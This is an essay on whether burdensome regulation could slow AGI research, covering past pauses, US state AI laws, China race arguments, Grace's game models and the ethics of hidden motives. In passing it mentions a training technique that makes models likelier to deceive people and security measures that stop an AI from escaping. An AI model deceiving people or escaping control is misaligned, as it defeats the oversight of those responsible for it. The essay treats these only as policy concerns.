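A rule delays research only while it is in force, and the people it inconveniences look for ways around it. In October 2014 the United States paused federal funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and two coronaviruses, but researchers could still do the work with other money. Officials also let about half of the 21 affected projects continue, and in December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a system of reviews. In May 2025 a presidential order halted funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

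One participant in the LessWrong debates of 2022 saw the pause on funding gain-of-function research as a warning for AI. The coronavirus researcher Ralph Baric had feared that the pause would end his work, but officials decided that his work did not count as gain-of-function research and kept funding it. The participant expected that if a law banned AGI research, companies would say they were only making tools.

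A restriction can also miss its target because of how it defines research. Hospitals in Michigan greatly reduced infections by having staff follow a short checklist when inserting tubes into patients' veins. In 2007 a federal office objected that the researchers collecting the results had not met the rules for experiments on people. Doctors could legally keep using the checklist, but nobody could collect data on it as research. The office relented after a public outcry. An AI company might similarly avoid a restriction on research by describing an experiment as routine product development.

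Some burdens have lasted far longer, such as the requirement to prove that a drug works, which is more than sixty years old. But in 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and approval times fell considerably. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the agency authorised vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery. Governments can therefore keep a rule and still remove most of the delay when they or a wealthy industry badly want the product. Lowenstein's agency would be vulnerable to this, because AI companies could easily pay for faster decisions.

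The restrictions on nuclear power also did not prove permanent, and after fifty years the government moved to loosen them. In May 2025 President Trump signed four orders that directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its radiation standards, including ALARA. The orders also set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050. One reason for the change was the electricity that AI data centres need. The orders cannot by themselves make reactors cheap, and builders may still face the problems with labour and management that Eash-Gates and colleagues describe.

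The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose whom to hire, were due to apply in August 2026, but a law that took effect days earlier postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Companies that had prepared for the original date had spent money and staff time, so the duties may have slowed some of them slightly. Supporters of slowing AI research who had counted on the duties themselves gained at most another two years of uncertainty.

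The longest-lasting rules in these examples followed a disaster or had strong public support, and the products they restricted usually had substitutes. Utilities could burn coal or gas instead of building reactors, and European farmers could plant ordinary maize. A government that wants advanced AI for economic growth or defence has no such obvious substitute. A serious AI accident could build support for regulation, as thalidomide did for the FDA, but a plan that depends on an accident might not slow research early on.

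### What would be different about AI

Selling a medicine is difficult to separate from researching it, because a company must test the drug on people to finish its research, and the FDA controls those tests. AI research needs no such trials, so a rule that covers only sales would not affect most of it. The EU's AI Act explicitly exempts research and testing done before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

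A ban on sales would still reduce the money available for research, as it seems to have done for reactors. The size of the reduction would depend on investors. Those who think AGI will be worth trillions of dollars may fund several years of research without revenue, but a long wait for approval could quickly end some projects whose investors need to see sales.

A regulator that controlled training runs would have a more direct effect, though its size would depend largely on when companies could apply for permission. Imagine a company that trains one model after another, spending six months on each. If it must wait six months for permission before each run, and cannot apply until the last one has finished, it produces one model a year instead of two. If it can apply for the next run when the current one starts, only the first run has to wait. During any wait, its researchers can improve their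 methods in smaller experiments that need no approval, so the next approved run will produce a better model than it would have at the start of the wait.

A compulsory wait of a given length also matters more in AI than it did in medicine, because AI research moves faster. An extra 20 months was a modest part of the time it took to develop a drug, but several generations of AI models can appear in that time. AI companies therefore have more reason to fight such a wait.

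Paperwork is likely to have less effect on AI research, because AI increasingly does the research itself. Economists often treat the pace of research as *L*ᵃ × *C*¹⁻ᵃ, where *L* is researchers' labour, *C* is computing power and *a* is the importance of labour, between 0 and 1. Suppose that committee meetings take up a day of each OpenAI employee's week, as Lowenstein hoped, so that *L* falls by a fifth. If labour and computing power matter equally, research slows by about 11%, and a result that would have taken five years arrives seven months late. If AI systems do most of the work and *a* is only 0.1, research slows by about 2%, and the same result arrives six weeks late. AI may also take over much of the paperwork, as O'Keefe and Frazier expect, which would shorten the delay further.

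A law that requires a person to approve each important step may be an exception. The faster AI systems worked, the larger the share of the total time that would go to waiting for approval.

### Guesses about how much bureaucracy could slow AI

Nobody has measured how far bureaucracy could slow AI research, and the few direct estimates are opinions. Lowenstein guessed that a bloated agency would halt AGI in at least 5% of cases. A LessWrong participant in 2022 was much more hopeful and gave policy a better than even chance of success if people seriously tried it, partly because only a few large companies could afford the research.

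The most specific estimate comes from a reader's 2026 comment on Plan A, which includes an attempt to slow improvements in AI methods. The reader doubted that governments could slow progress more than twofold this way, and imagined an Indian company publishing a vague account of a new training technique. The American regulator has 200 employees, some of whom joined because they worry about a data centre harming fish, and it is also handling complaints that a European model is biased and a Brazilian one too persuasive. By the time it raises the Indian technique with its counterparts, other companies have probably copied it. Months later, signs appear that the technique makes models more likely to deceive people, and the president has to persuade several other leaders to give it up.

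The reader thought that this bureaucracy would slow companies somewhat, but that those most willing to bend the rules would gain an advantage. Chips and the factories that make them seemed much easier to control because they are physical objects. The example is fiction, and the reader conceded that AI assistants might make officials more effective than it suggests. But the regulator in the example has a clear purpose and international backing. Lowenstein's agency, with its vague duties and conflicting demands, would be unlikely to understand new techniques any better, though it would not need to if it could refuse permission.

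Halving the pace of improvement in methods would slow AI progress by less than half, because computing power would keep growing. In the overhang example above, computing power doubles every year, and better methods halve the amount needed for a given result every eight months. Together these are equivalent to 2.5 doublings of computing power a year. If bureaucracy halved the pace of improvement in methods without affecting the growth of computing power, the total would fall to 1.75 doublings a year, and five years of progress would take about seven. Someone as worried as Lowenstein might value the two extra years greatly, but he would get them only if the rules held for the whole seven years and applied to every company close to the lead.

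## Who would be slowed, and who would not

Lowenstein wanted to slow all AI research and accepted that this would hold back harmless projects too. But an agency would not slow everyone equally. Delaying AGI by two years achieves little if alignment researchers spend most of that time on paperwork, or if the most careful company drops out and a careless one takes its place. Supporters of regulatory burden therefore need to know whom it would slow most, and there are good reasons to think it would often be the wrong people.

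### Large companies and start-ups

Many compliance costs are about the same for companies of any size. A start-up has to read the same law as Google, and designing a test for dangerous abilities takes about as much work at either company. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), Scott Alexander put the cost of the tests in recent AI safety bills at $25 million. He started from the budgets of two non-profits that do similar tests, which he estimated at $5 million and $15 million a year, and added more because companies pay higher salaries. The table shows what $25 million a year would mean to companies of different sizes.

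| Annual revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.05% |
| $5 billion | 0.5% |
| $500 million | 5% |
| $50 million | 50% |

The expense would hardly affect the largest company, while the smallest would probably stop making that kind of model or sell itself to a larger company. If the companies that gave up were never close to AGI, the rule would not have delayed AGI.

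The rule could even bring AGI closer. Suppose start-ups earn a total of $2 billion a year and the rule drives them all out of business. If half of their customers' spending moves to the company with $50 billion in revenue, that company gains $1 billion in sales for $25 million in compliance costs, and can put some of the difference into research. One of the four short stories in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes a similar outcome. Congress requires a licence for any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Every useful open-source model, which anyone could have downloaded and changed, becomes illegal, so customers have to buy from the largest companies, whose profits double. An unemployed open-source developer complains that the law gave a monopoly to the people who had talked about "trying to make God".

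Large companies can therefore have good reason to welcome burdensome rules, and they may be able to shape them. Regulatory capture can happen without bribery, because an agency that writes rules for training runs needs staff who understand training runs, and most people who do either work for large AI companies or might want to. Those companies can also send experts to every hearing, while a start-up may not learn about a rule until it is final.

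One reader of Lowenstein's post thought the FDA impedes progress so well because established drug companies have captured it, so that it protects their profits whatever its official mission. The reader expected AI companies to capture an AI agency too, and to use it to get official approval for risky work. Another reader doubted that this would defeat Lowenstein's purpose, because applying for approval takes time even if the approval is worthless, and having it does not make a model more likely to go wrong. A third thought capture might help, because a few protected companies could agree on precautions more easily than many competitors could.

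The third reader's argument is weaker because start-ups are not driving the race. The companies closest to AGI are already few and large, and removing their smallest competitors would not give them much more reason to trust one another. The second reader's answer depends on the stamp being slow to get, but an agency under the industry's influence could issue stamps quickly to the largest companies and slowly to everyone else.

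### Exemptions for small companies

Legislators can spare small companies the heaviest duties by applying them only above a certain size. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sets two tiers. Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations is a frontier developer and must publish basic information about each new model and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. A frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before is a large frontier developer. It must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. From 2028, it must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance.

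Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), no earlier American law required outside audits of large AI developers. Because the threshold includes affiliates' revenue, a large company cannot avoid the law by moving its AI work into a subsidiary that has no revenue. The audits are also affordable for every company that must pay for them. A $5 million audit would cost less than 1% of revenue even for a company just over the threshold.

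New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses the same two thresholds. An earlier version defined large developers by their spending, with the $100 million threshold mentioned above, but the final version, which the governor signed in March 2026, uses revenue instead. It also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier size, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The cut brought New York closer to California's law, so although one might expect such a cut from a captured legislature, it isn't proof of capture.

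The switch to revenue matters because a company can train a dangerous model without selling much. A laboratory could raise $5 billion from investors, spend it all on one attempt at AGI and sell nothing. The earlier text would have classed it as a large developer, but the final text gives it only the lighter duties. The attorney general could not seek penalties if it broke them, because those penalties apply only to large developers. Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly has a related weakness. According to its findings, smaller companies' models may also pose a catastrophic risk in the future, and the state may then need another law.

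Even so, these thresholds mostly put the burden where someone worried about AGI would want it, though the duties are too light to slow the companies much. A heavier law with the same thresholds would better suit people who want to slow AI research through regulatory burden. But Lowenstein planned to win votes by adding whatever each faction asked for, and those factions would not all want rules for the same few companies.

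Colorado's AI Act of 2024 shows that such additions can burden organizations that use AI more than the companies that train it. The act deals with discrimination, one of the two subjects Lowenstein used as examples. According to Astral Codex Ten, schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions must check every year whether it discriminates, notify the people affected and let them appeal. Alexander expected this to frighten small businesses and charities, while the companies that train the models would barely notice. Those companies could lose some customers because of the law, but it would not take up a day of their researchers' week.

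### Alignment researchers

Aiyen had warned Lowenstein that regulation would interfere with alignment research. Another participant described how this might happen to MIRI, Yudkowsky's non-profit institute. Even if Congress exempted alignment research, a court might read the exemption so narrowly that MIRI would come under the agency's rules as soon as it used a computer. DeepMind could pay its compliance costs and carry on, but MIRI might have to close, even though the law's supporters had been trying to protect its work.

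A fixed compliance burden hurts small institutes for the same reason it hurts start-ups. If compliance takes two full-time employees at an organisation of any size, an institute with 20 staff loses 10% of its labour, and a company with 5,000 loses 0.04%. If research slows in proportion and AGI would otherwise be ten years away, the rule delays AGI by about a day and a half, and the institute completes roughly a tenth less alignment research before it arrives.

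Slowing AI can be valuable even if it also slows safety research, as long as it slows capabilities research more. A later LessWrong comment set a stricter condition than necessary when it concluded that slowing AI is valuable only if safety research does not slow. If capabilities research slows by 20% and alignment research by 10%, alignment researchers still get more done before AGI, because the extra time outweighs their slower pace. But if they work in small organisations and capabilities researchers work in large ones, they are likely to get less done, because fixed costs weigh more on small organisations.

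One reader replied to the participant's warning about MIRI that they found it hard to imagine anyone regulating the institute. The reader argued that regulators usually step in when a product could harm its customers, and that MIRI has no product. They also thought that even an agency preoccupied with trivial issues would be more likely to support the companies' safety teams than to obstruct them.

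Recent laws support the first part of this reply. New York exempts academic research at the state's universities. It does not exempt non-profit institutes, but they rarely need an exemption, because an institute that never trains a model above the computing threshold is not a frontier developer. In both New York and Illinois, giving outsiders access to a model mainly for evaluation does not count as releasing it. A company can therefore let alignment researchers test an unreleased model without first publishing the report that a release would require.

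But those laws do little to slow research, and the reply is weaker when applied to a law that would slow it. To slow AI research substantially, an agency would probably have to control training runs or access to computing power, which alignment researchers also need. In one of the stories in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a laboratory requests computing power for a harmless experiment on how models work internally. The agency refuses several times without explanation, while approving very large runs by AI companies and military contractors. The laboratory's staff work out that the forms were written for those companies, which officials regard as national assets. One of them protests that Congress created the agency to prevent extinction. A colleague replies that the agency has no such goal and just follows procedures left behind by a coalition whose members wanted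 incompatible things.

Lowenstein's agency would have come from such a coalition. The story is fictional, but its author offers a real parallel in American environmental law, which has exemptions to speed up oil and gas projects but none for many similar renewable projects.

In another of the stories, Alice, a safety researcher at a large company, suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities that the standard tests missed. The regulator is holding up the model because it is slightly worse than the last one at recognising people with facial tattoos, piercings or partly shaved heads. Her manager agrees that this hardly matters, but tells her not to say so in an email. He then orders her to work only on getting the model approved, because approval is the safety team's job. The rules predate the technique that worries her.

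How often safety researchers were moved to compliance work would depend on whether companies hired more people to deal with the regulator or used existing staff. There is some evidence that compliance would not take them far from research. A reader of the blog Strange Loop Canon reported that, for companies with the most advanced models, complying with the EU's AI Act mostly means testing those models in ways that resemble applied research, and that staff are generally happy to do it. Tests for dangerous abilities can also teach safety researchers something. But Lowenstein deliberately asked for duties that would teach them nothing, such as forms about jobs, and a manager might well give those forms to the safety team.

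### Careful companies and careless ones

In his 2022 essay, Alexander asked readers whether they would rather see OpenAI build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook build it in 2044. The four-year delay might not be worthwhile if it put a less careful company in the lead. Grace summarized the worry that criticism of AI progress would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, so the reckless ones would get there first.

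Regulation can have this effect too, especially when its wording is vague, because vague wording mainly slows companies that worry about what a law means. Suppose a law forbids companies to release a model that poses an "unreasonable" risk, and two companies get the same ambiguous test result. The first delays its model for three months to investigate. The second asks its lawyers for a memo saying that the risk is reasonable, and releases the model that day. Unless an official checks, the second company has the revenue from three extra months of sales to spend on its next model. The first has lost that time because it tried to do what the legislators wanted.

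Small fines make the difference larger. The maximum penalty for a repeated violation in New York is $3 million, which a company with $30 billion in annual revenue receives in less than an hour. A company that thinks only about money would accept the fine if breaking the rule saved it even a day. The law would still restrain a company that cared about obeying it or feared for its reputation.

Careful companies also make more promises that they can break. Under the New York State Senate's final text, a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published framework. A company that promises to test its models every week but tests them every two weeks would be in violation, even though it tests more often than a company that complies by promising one test a year and running it. The first company therefore has a reason to promise less next year. Illinois's audits would protect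 honest competitors by catching a company that lied about following its framework, but an auditor who checks compliance can approve a company that promised very little and did it. The company also chooses and pays its auditor. SB 315 bars either from having a financial interest in the other and forbids payment that depends on the findings, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again may still hesitate to write a harsh report.

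A well-aimed rule can burden careless companies more than careful ones. New York's legislators found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not every company gave the public enough information. A law requiring what careful companies already do adds little to their costs and forces the others to catch up. To write such a law, legislators have to know which practices make AI safer. Someone who supports a rule because it is burdensome has no reason to prefer requiring those practices, and may even avoid it, because the leading companies could comply most easily.

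### How much safety rules would help China

American rules do not bind Chinese companies in China, which Alexander in 2022 considered the biggest problem with regulating AI. By 2025 he had decided that the safety rules under discussion were too light to matter. He guessed that training OpenAI's next major model would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so $25 million of testing would add at most 0.1%. People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staffing and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested a total of 1%. He allowed perhaps another 1% for independent audits and chips that report their location, which he expected safety advocates to demand next.

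By Alexander's count, the United States had ten times as much computing power as China. If rules made training 2% more expensive, American companies could train models about 9.8 times as large as China's best instead of 10 times. He equated the tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. At that rate, the 2% increase would shorten the lead by three to six days.

He thought decisions about chip exports mattered far more. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026, according to figures he took from the Institute for Progress. Smuggling at its usual rate would reduce that ratio to 10, and open sales of advanced chips would reduce it to about 2. Some safety rules might help the United States stay ahead. California's SB 53 makes companies disclose how they protect their models from theft, and defences that stop an AI from escaping can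 also keep out spies.

In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan agreed with most of these points but not with the conclusion. He objected that a company cannot keep compliance separate from the rest of its work. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 people, 2.5% of the staff, and Krishnan was sure that it slows the company by much more than 2.5%. He also expected talented young researchers to avoid employers with a lot of compliance work. He added that rules tend to grow once an agency exists to enforce them, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the September 2001 attacks.

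Alexander replied that he had already counted this friction. He had put testing alone at 0.1%, then multiplied that by ten to account for the complexity and delay that people at the laboratories had described to him. Krishnan accepted 1–2% as a reasonable insider's guess at the extra cost, but argued that friction is more like a limit on how fast an organisation can move than like a tax.

A small difference in speed adds up. If the United States leads China by a year and its rules slow American companies but not Chinese ones, a 1% slowdown would shrink the lead by 18 days over five years. A 10% slowdown would shrink it by six months, and a 20% slowdown would eliminate it. Neither writer measured the slowdown. Alexander at least asked people who would have to do the work, whereas Krishnan's figure for Facebook counts employees, not the delay they cause. But some evidence already supports Krishnan's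 warning that rules grow. Alexander had listed independent audits among the demands that would come if safety advocates did better than they expected, and Illinois required them the following July.

Supporters of regulatory burden cannot use Alexander's answer to the China argument. He was defending light rules, and he wrote that Chinese competition would become a relevant objection if safety rules ever grew strong enough to slow American AI substantially. A rule that adds 1% to the cost of training would not give these supporters the delay they want, and the 1% figure does not cover rules that would. Readers of Astral Codex Ten thought even his own examples exceeded his estimate. One said location checks would require companies to redesign how they sell chips and run data centres. Another said safety advocates often ask for a limit on the size of training runs, which would cost far more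 than 1%. A third said a country can sensibly adopt light rules alone, but heavy ones make little sense without an international agreement.

### Whether other countries would overtake

Slowing American companies would do less to help China if Chinese companies depend on American discoveries. Alexander thinks that most advances in either country soon spread to the other or are stolen. If so, slower American research would leave China with less to copy. One LessWrong participant went further and argued that slowing the United States alone could be good. In this participant's view, Chinese companies have little interest in racing to AGI and would become interested only if American companies persuaded them there was a race.

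Krishnan doubted that this would last. The head of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, has said he believes in superintelligence, and the Chinese government can move large amounts of money quickly when it sees a strategic opportunity. Alexander answered that a government expecting superintelligence within five years would not force its companies to use inferior Chinese chips, as China was rumoured to be doing. That is evidence of what China wanted in 2025, but if a regulatory burden took ten years to produce its benefits, Beijing could change its mind in the meantime.

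The legal scholar Abiri (2025) also disputes the China argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so he thinks it foolish to give up safety rules for a lead that lasts only months. He also argues that clear, well-designed rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that much of the fear of regulation serves companies that want to avoid being regulated. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives examples, including a newspaper advertisement in which the head of an AI company told President Trump that America must win the "AI War".

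These points do little to support Lowenstein's proposal. Abiri defends clear rules because they reduce uncertainty, which Lowenstein wanted to increase with vague ones. If Chinese systems are only months behind and can advance without American help, a burden on American companies alone would delay AGI by only months.

States can apply their rules to foreign companies to some degree. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the new state laws apply to any developer whose models people in California, New York or Illinois can use, which covers practically every major developer in the world. A Chinese company would have to comply if it wanted American customers, but it could instead give up those customers and continue its research at home, where Illinois officials could not inspect it.

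American researchers could leave as well. In the third of four stories in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a frightening film leads the United States to shut down its AI laboratories. Some researchers move to India and Australia, which the United States cannot pressure because it needs them as allies against China. Within one to four years, AI is back to where it was before the ban. More countries are now working on it, including some that care little about alignment, and the safety research done on weak models in the meantime turns out to be nearly useless. The author doubts events would unfold exactly this way but thinks something similar could happen.

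How much it matters which country is slowed depends on what AI turns out to be. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that nobody came to rule the world by getting electricity first, and that every developed country now has it. If AI is like electricity, a country that falls a few years behind can catch up. If AI is nearly certain to kill everyone, it hardly matters which country builds it. The China argument is strongest between these extremes, where the first country to build superintelligence might control it and gain enormous power, but might also destroy the world.

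### Grace's race games

Grace used simple games to work out when a country in that position should race. She began with an ordinary arms race, in which a country loses 1 by building a weapon and takes 10 from the other if it builds alone. Each country does better by building, whatever the other does. She then changed the rules so that if either country builds, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which both lose 10. If there is no catastrophe, a country that builds alone still takes 10 from the other.

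A country that builds alone always loses 1. It also has a 50% chance of losing 10 and a 50% chance of gaining 10, so its expected result is −1. The other country loses 10 either way. If both build, neither takes anything from the other, and each has an expected result of −1 − 5 = −6. The table gives the first country's expected result, then the second's.

| | Second country builds | Second country waits |
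|---|---|---|
| **First country builds** | −6, −6 | −1, −10 |
| **First country waits** | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each country now does best to match the other. If its rival builds, a country gets −6 by building and −10 by waiting. If its rival waits, it gets −1 by building and 0 by waiting. With these costs, matching is the best choice when the chance of catastrophe is between 45% and 90%. Below that range building is always better, and above it waiting is always better. Grace warned that she had made up the numbers and that extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of building AI. She argued that racing is not necessarily wise just because countries are rivals.

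The game also covers the case where only the first country burdens its AI industry. Suppose both countries are building, and paperwork raises the first country's cost from 1 to 3. It now expects −8, which is still better than the −10 it would get by waiting, so it keeps building. The chance of catastrophe stays at 50%, and the burden only makes the first country poorer. The first country stops only if the extra cost exceeds 4. If its rival continues, the first country then expects −10, the rival's expected payoff rises from −6 to −1, and the world is no safer.

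A burden that heavy could still work if the rival stopped in response, since stopping would give it 0 instead of −1. But the rival would have to notice that the first country had stopped, expect it to stay stopped, and agree that the danger was high. If the rival put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, it would expect to gain 5 by building alone, and would go ahead. Paperwork would give the rival little sign of restraint, as in Carlsmith's example above, and a country that had hidden its reason for slowing down could hardly use that reason to persuade its rival to do the same.

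Grace also argued that if only fear of China keeps the United States from restraining AI, then China is in an excellent position to reduce the danger, because it could propose that both countries slow down and expect the United States to agree.

The simple game leaves out how carefully countries build AI. In a more complicated model, Grace had each side divide its effort between safety and capabilities, with some of its safety research also helping the other side. In one example, AI that nobody has aligned has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking the world into some mediocre state. The rival puts everything into capabilities and would make somewhat worse use of victory. If the first side puts everything into safety, its chance of building AGI first falls from 50% to zero. It still does best in the model by doing so, though most people would probably expect racing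 to be the right choice, because half of the benefit of its safety work reaches the rival, and that is worth more than the chance of winning.

Grace did not think the model was very good, and its results change with its assumptions. Still, the example gives a reason to accept losing a race if the effort withdrawn from capabilities goes into safety research that the winner can use. A rule that made companies study the dangers of their models might have that effect. Lowenstein's forms would take American engineers away from capabilities without helping the winner, in China or anywhere else, make its AI safe.

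## Whether it is honest and lawful to back a rule for an unstated reason

Suppose a bill would require AI companies to report every year on how their systems affect jobs, and a campaigner supports it because the reports would take up researchers' time. She could give that reason at a public hearing, which would be honest, but the bill would probably fail. She could support the bill without giving a reason. She could say that workers deserve warning of layoffs, which she believes, though she would never have campaigned for the bill for that reason. Or she could say that the reports will save jobs, though she thinks they will save none.

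Claiming that the reports will save jobs would be a lie by anyone's definition. People disagree mostly about whether it is dishonest to keep quiet about a motive or to offer reasons that are true but minor. Either can mislead listeners about what the campaigner wants, even if everything she says is true. Opponents of regulation face the same temptation. Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that his public writing on one subject had stressed innovation and the spread of technology because those arguments suited the debate at the time. He believed them, but he was motivated by a longer-term concern about power.

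### The essay on lying

The harshest attack on this kind of reticence is *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, which Connor Leahy and Gabe published in October 2023. Leahy ran the AI start-up Conjecture and had long called for a halt to AGI. He and Gabe kept meeting people who privately agreed with them but thought a halt was infeasible. These people publicly backed only milder measures so that politicians would take them seriously, and were careful never to say anything false. Leahy and Gabe still call them liars, because they define lying as hiding one's beliefs in ways that predictably mislead others, whatever the intention.

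Leahy and Gabe's main example was support for responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to add safeguards or stop if its models reach certain levels of danger. Many people in AI safety praised these policies much more loudly than they voiced their belief that a saner world would stop building AGI. This made it harder for others to call for a halt. When Leahy and Gabe did so, listeners told them that most of the field disagreed.

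Leahy and Gabe wanted prominent organisations to say publicly that AGI progress should stop and that otherwise there was more than a 10% chance that everyone would die. Laboratory staff and executives who agreed would say the same, and everyone who had spoken up could then work openly towards a halt. Leahy and Gabe accepted that honest people would lose influence at first, but thought people should be honest even if honesty seemed to make catastrophe more likely.

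By this standard, the campaigner lies if she talks about layoffs. She probably also lies if she stays silent, since people at a hearing about jobs will assume she cares about jobs.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that hardly anyone uses "lie" so broadly, and that Leahy and Gabe had won their argument by redefining the word. The reader also pointed out that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as she doesn't deny that she would prefer $20.

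The wage example is a good defence of people who wanted a halt and settled for scaling policies, but it does not help supporters of regulatory burden. The allies of a campaigner for a $15 wage also want higher wages and disagree with her only about the amount. The campaigner for job reports, however, wants something that her allies may never have considered and that makes the reports less useful to them.

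Another reader worried that the essay would lead people to mistake real disagreement for dishonesty, since many staff at the organisations it named might not want a halt. An animal-rights campaigner doubted that any social movement had succeeded without compromise. OliviaJ, in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, agreed that people who withhold their beliefs make it harder for everyone else to be honest, but thought the accusations of lying and cowardice were mistaken. OliviaJ had once held views much like the essay's but became more sympathetic to people who work with the government after moving to Washington.

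A follow-up post, *On lies and liars*, addresses the complaint that omissions are not lies. One critic had argued that leaving something out must be different from lying, because witnesses in court swear to tell the whole truth as well as nothing but the truth. The critic may be right about the meaning of the word "lie", but the oath forbids omissions as well as lies.

Sam Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023 shows why an omission can matter. A senator quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then turned to jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, the AI researcher Gary Marcus, told the senators that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said he feared that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", but still did not mention extinction. One of the essay's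 readers called this a lie of omission. The senators were trying to find out what they needed to regulate, so Altman had a stronger duty to tell them than in a casual conversation. By the same reasoning, the campaigner's silence is easier to defend if nobody has asked why she supports the bill.

### Plans that fail if people know about them

In 1795 Immanuel Kant proposed a test for political plans that affect other people's rights. A plan is unjust if announcing it would defeat it by making everyone oppose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this hypothetical publicity, since the planner only has to imagine telling people. One of Kant's examples is a government that intends to break its treaties whenever its survival seems to require it. If it announced this, other governments would stop making treaties with it.

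Lowenstein did announce his plan on a public forum, and parts of it might still work if it were more widely known. A legislator who wants rules on discrimination may not care why the sponsor offers them. But Lowenstein wanted vague rules that would waste time and might contradict one another. A legislator who knew this would realise that she was getting a bad discrimination law, and could well withdraw her vote. To the extent that the plan depends on her not knowing, it fails Kant's test.

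Kant also proposed a positive principle, that a plan which needs publicity to succeed is consistent with both justice and good politics. *Kant and the Two Principles of Publicity* (2020) argues that publicity connects much of Kant's political thought. A verified slowdown by the United States and China fits the positive principle well, because each country has to see that the other has slowed down.

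Failing the test is better treated as a reason for suspicion than as proof of injustice. Kant used the test to condemn all rebellion, since rebels cannot announce their plans in advance, even though he thought a deposed tyrant suffered no injustice. Few people today would agree that all rebellion is wrong. Passing the test proves even less, as Kant recognised, because someone powerful enough can announce an unjust plan and carry it out anyway.

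The political philosopher John Rawls made publicity a condition on moral principles, meaning that people should choose them on the understanding that everyone will know them. In *Publicity in morality*, the philosopher Brad Hooker defends a similar requirement that moral rules be suitable to be widely known, taught, and used to justify behaviour.

A rule that let campaigners give false reasons for laws when their cause was important enough would do badly on this requirement. If everyone learned the rule at school, voters would discount what campaigners told them, so the permission would be of little use.

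### Reasons that citizens owe one another

Governments enforce laws even against people who disagree with those laws. Rawls argued that citizens who support a law on a fundamental question therefore owe one another reasons that others could reasonably accept, and that they must sincerely believe those reasons are enough to justify the law.

This standard is useful for people with mixed motives. The campaigner can talk about layoffs as long as she thinks warning workers would be enough to justify the reports, even though she cares more about delay. Her response to an amendment that gave workers the same information at a tenth of the cost would show whether she believes this. Someone who supports a rule because it is burdensome will usually fail this standard, since cost counts against a rule judged by its stated purpose.

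Rawls's standard would not stop her from giving her real reason, because anyone can accept that preventing human extinction is a good reason for a law. But many people don't believe that the danger is real or that delay would reduce it. If she hid her reason, she would be keeping evidence on those questions from them.

Deceiving someone for their own good can also wrong them. *Let the lie come into the world, even dominate the world* gives the example of a man who robs a bank, gives the money to a friend, and says he won it at poker. The friend may be better off, but the lie took away the chance to refuse stolen money. A legislator who votes for job reports without knowing that they are meant to slow AI research is in a similar position. She may have wanted slower research anyway, but she had no chance to decide whether to vote for it.

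### The defence of secrecy

The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian who judged actions by their effects on everyone's happiness, rejected the publicity requirement. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he argued that an action may be right if done secretly but wrong if done openly, because people who see it might copy it badly or lose respect for a useful rule. He thought most people would misuse this doctrine, so he concluded that it would be better to keep it fairly secret too. Hooker wrote *Publicity in morality* in reply to Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, two modern philosophers who share Sidgwick's view.

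For Sidgwick, then, even the campaigner's outright lie could be right if it did enough good and nobody found out. Secrecy would be hard to keep here, because passing a law involves hundreds of legislators and aides, along with lobbyists and donors, and some of them would have to know or guess the plan. Anyone can also read Lowenstein's post. If the plan came out, people might stop believing other warnings about AI.

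Critics also object to what Sidgwick's view implies about the people kept uninformed. Bernard Williams called it "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, because under it a small group decides what everyone else is fit to know.

A less radical defence is that in ordinary politics legislators often vote for the same bill for different reasons, and nobody expects them to list their motives. A senator might support a defence budget because it pays for a factory in her state. Her colleagues know that senators do this and can discount her speeches about national security. This is a reasonable defence of staying silent about a motive, and even of emphasising the reason an audience will like best. It does not excuse giving a false reason, because coalition partners can bargain sensibly only if they can trust what they tell one another about the bill. It is also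 a weak defence for someone whose partners would leave if they knew her aim.

Other defenders of secrecy argue that AI is dangerous enough to override the duty to be honest. With 8.2 billion people alive, a lie that lowered the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save an expected 8.2 million lives. Most people think it is right to lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding, so it is hard to argue that honesty always comes first. But the murderer has no claim to the information, since he would use it to kill. Voters and legislators do have a claim to know the real reason for a rule, because they are entitled to decide what laws to pass and their own lives depend on the decision.

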